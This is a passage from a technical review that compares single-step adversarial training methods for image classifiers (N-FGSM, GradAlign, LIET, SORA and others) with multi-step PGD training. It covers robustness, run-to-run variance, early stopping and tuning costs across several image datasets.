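Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass standard PGD training. The claim that they surpass it depends mostly on comparisons with a PGD network trained without weight averaging. The other methods used weight averaging, so the fair comparison is with the PGD network that also used it. That network was more robust than every single-step method on both CIFAR datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, LIET led it by 0.1 percentage points, which is within the variation between runs.

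LIET still came very close in 37% of the training time on CIFAR-10. But its clean accuracy was 1.7 points lower than that of averaged PGD training on CIFAR-10 and 7.1 points lower on CIFAR-100. Pan and Yao also helped develop LIET, so an independent comparison would be useful.

The benchmark confirms that N-FGSM is three times as fast as GradAlign, with nearly equal robustness on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, GradAlign took ten hours, two hours longer than PGD training, and produced a less robust model. FGSM-PCO performed well on CIFAR-10 but was less robust than plain FGSM on Tiny ImageNet, although its clean accuracy there, 59.7%, was among the highest.

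AutoAttack also reduced some of the apparent gains. Under 50-step PGD on CIFAR-10, LIET scored 56.0% and averaged PGD training scored 54.2%, but averaged PGD training scored higher under AutoAttack.

### The remaining gap at 8/255 and 16/255

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best repaired single-step methods nearly match multi-step training. In the benchmark, LIET was half a percentage point behind averaged PGD training, and N-FGSM was 2.7 points behind. Teymourian and colleagues found almost the same difference for N-FGSM with shorter training and the same type of network, 44.0% compared with 46.5% for PGD-10.

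The gap is larger on SVHN. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured robust accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack and found 42.1% for GradAlign and 52.1% for PGD-10 training at 8/255. At 12/255, the figures were 24.0% and 38.3%.

At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, GradAlign was about four points behind PGD-10 training under the same attack, and AutoAttack reduced its robust accuracy from 28.9% to 20.6%. Plain FGSM and FGSM with a random start both fell to zero, so the repair works, but it does not replace multi-step training. de Jorge and colleagues also found that the gap between N-FGSM and PGD-10 widens as the perturbation budget grows. They suggest that a larger region contains many more possible perturbations and that PGD searches it more thoroughly. Another possible reason is that the loss has to stay nearly linear over a longer distance for one step to succeed, which may restrict what the network can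 learn.

### Larger networks and other images

Good results on a ResNet-18 do not always carry over to a wider network. Teymourian and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28 at 8/255 and measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GradAlign | 43.6% | 7.7% |
| ELLE | 16.9% | 0.7% |
| N-FGSM | 45.3% | 23.7% |
| SORA | 45.0% | 23.8% |
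| PGD-10 | 47.2% | 25.2% |

N-FGSM and SORA stayed within about two percentage points of PGD-10 on both datasets, while GradAlign and ELLE failed on CIFAR-100. With this network on Tiny ImageNet, SORA did worse than N-FGSM (14.3% against 16.6%), although SORA's clean accuracy was six points higher. This result contradicts the paper's claim that SORA matches or surpasses the best fast methods in every setting.

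The dataset can matter even more than the size of the network. On PathMNIST with a PreActResNet-18, SORA reached 35.5% under AutoAttack and ELLE 34.6%, while N-FGSM and GradAlign were below 2%. Multi-step training was more robust than all four repairs. PGD-2, which adds a single gradient step to training, reached 40.8%, and PGD-10 reached 50.7%.

Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, seem less prone to collapse on ordinary photographs. In one run per method on CIFAR-10, a small transformer scored 21.9% after plain FGSM training, 21.5% with N-FGSM and 22.2% with PGD-2. Plain FGSM training did not collapse there, but all these networks were much less robust than the convolutional ones. On PathMNIST, however, the transformer scored only 8.0% after plain FGSM training, compared with 25.7% with SORA and 43.1% with PGD-2.

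Evidence from ImageNet is limited because training takes so long. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, GradAlign brought no benefit because plain FGSM training did not collapse, and only FGSM with a random start failed, at 6/255. At the same budget, de Jorge and colleagues found instead that plain FGSM training collapsed to 0.1% robust accuracy, while FGSM with a random start reached 16.5% and N-FGSM 17.1%. These conflicting results suggest that 6/255 is close to the limit for single-step training on ImageNet, where chance or small differences in the setup can decide the outcome.

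Teymourian and colleagues also tested perturbations of 8/255 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Under AutoAttack, plain FGSM had no robustness, while robust accuracy was 15.5% for N-FGSM, 17.2% for AAER and 18.6% for SORA. SORA also had the highest clean accuracy, 57.3%, about eight points above N-FGSM. These figures come from single runs. The three ImageNet comparisons show that some repairs avoid the collapse on larger photographs, but none includes a network trained on PGD examples, so they don't show how close the repairs come to multi-step training.

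### Longer training, early stopping and tuning

The main repairs can still work in longer training. GradAlign did not collapse at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 in runs of up to 200 epochs, and N-FGSM also remained stable on a long schedule. Like PGD training, both benefit from early stopping because of robust overfitting.

Early stopping also hides failures, because choosing the best network by PGD-10 accuracy, as the benchmark does, discards most of the collapsed ones. This probably explains how even plain FGSM training scored 37.3% on CIFAR-10. The benchmark therefore measures the best robustness a method can reach, not whether the method can train unmonitored without collapsing.

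This selection can also miss a failure. ELLE averaged 32.5% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25 points, which fits two runs near 47% and one near 3%. Under PGD-10, it averaged 50.7% with a standard deviation of only 3.5 points, so all three networks must have scored at least 45%. The failed network apparently passed the test used to select it because of gradient masking.

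Similar failures show up in other results as a wide spread between runs. Teymourian and colleagues report an average accuracy of 14.2% under AutoAttack for the random start on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, with a standard deviation of 20.0 points. One run at 42.5% and two at zero would produce these figures. With a PreActResNet-18, which arranges the same kinds of layers slightly differently, the average was 42.5% and no run failed, so testing only this network would have missed the problem.

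The training recipe can also matter more than the choice of repair. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, N-FGSM reached 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack in Teymourian and colleagues' 30-epoch runs and 47.8% in the 100-epoch benchmark, which added weight averaging and label smoothing. PGD training improved by about as much, from 46.5% to 50.5%. A new method that combines a new attack with a better recipe could therefore appear to beat an older baseline by four points even if the attack contributes nothing.

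The methods also differ in how much tuning they need. N-FGSM's default noise strength of 2ε worked in nearly all the original experiments with a PreActResNet-18. With a WideResNet-28, de Jorge and colleagues had to double the noise strength at 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and shorten the gradient step at 10/255 and 12/255 on SVHN. They found no competitive GradAlign setting for this network on SVHN at 6/255 or above, although they acknowledge that further tuning might find one.

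Teymourian and colleagues kept SORA's settings fixed across datasets and networks, which is the strongest argument for their method. However, they had made limited use of PathMNIST while choosing the settings for SORA and its competitors, so it was not an entirely new test. For several older methods, they found no settings that worked on PathMNIST, or only settings that made the results on CIFAR-10 much worse. Such searches can use up the time that a single-step method saves. In the benchmark, one PGD run on CIFAR-10 took about as long as 3.6 runs of N-FGSM, so anyone who needs four N-FGSM runs to find a stable setting would have finished sooner with one run of PGD.
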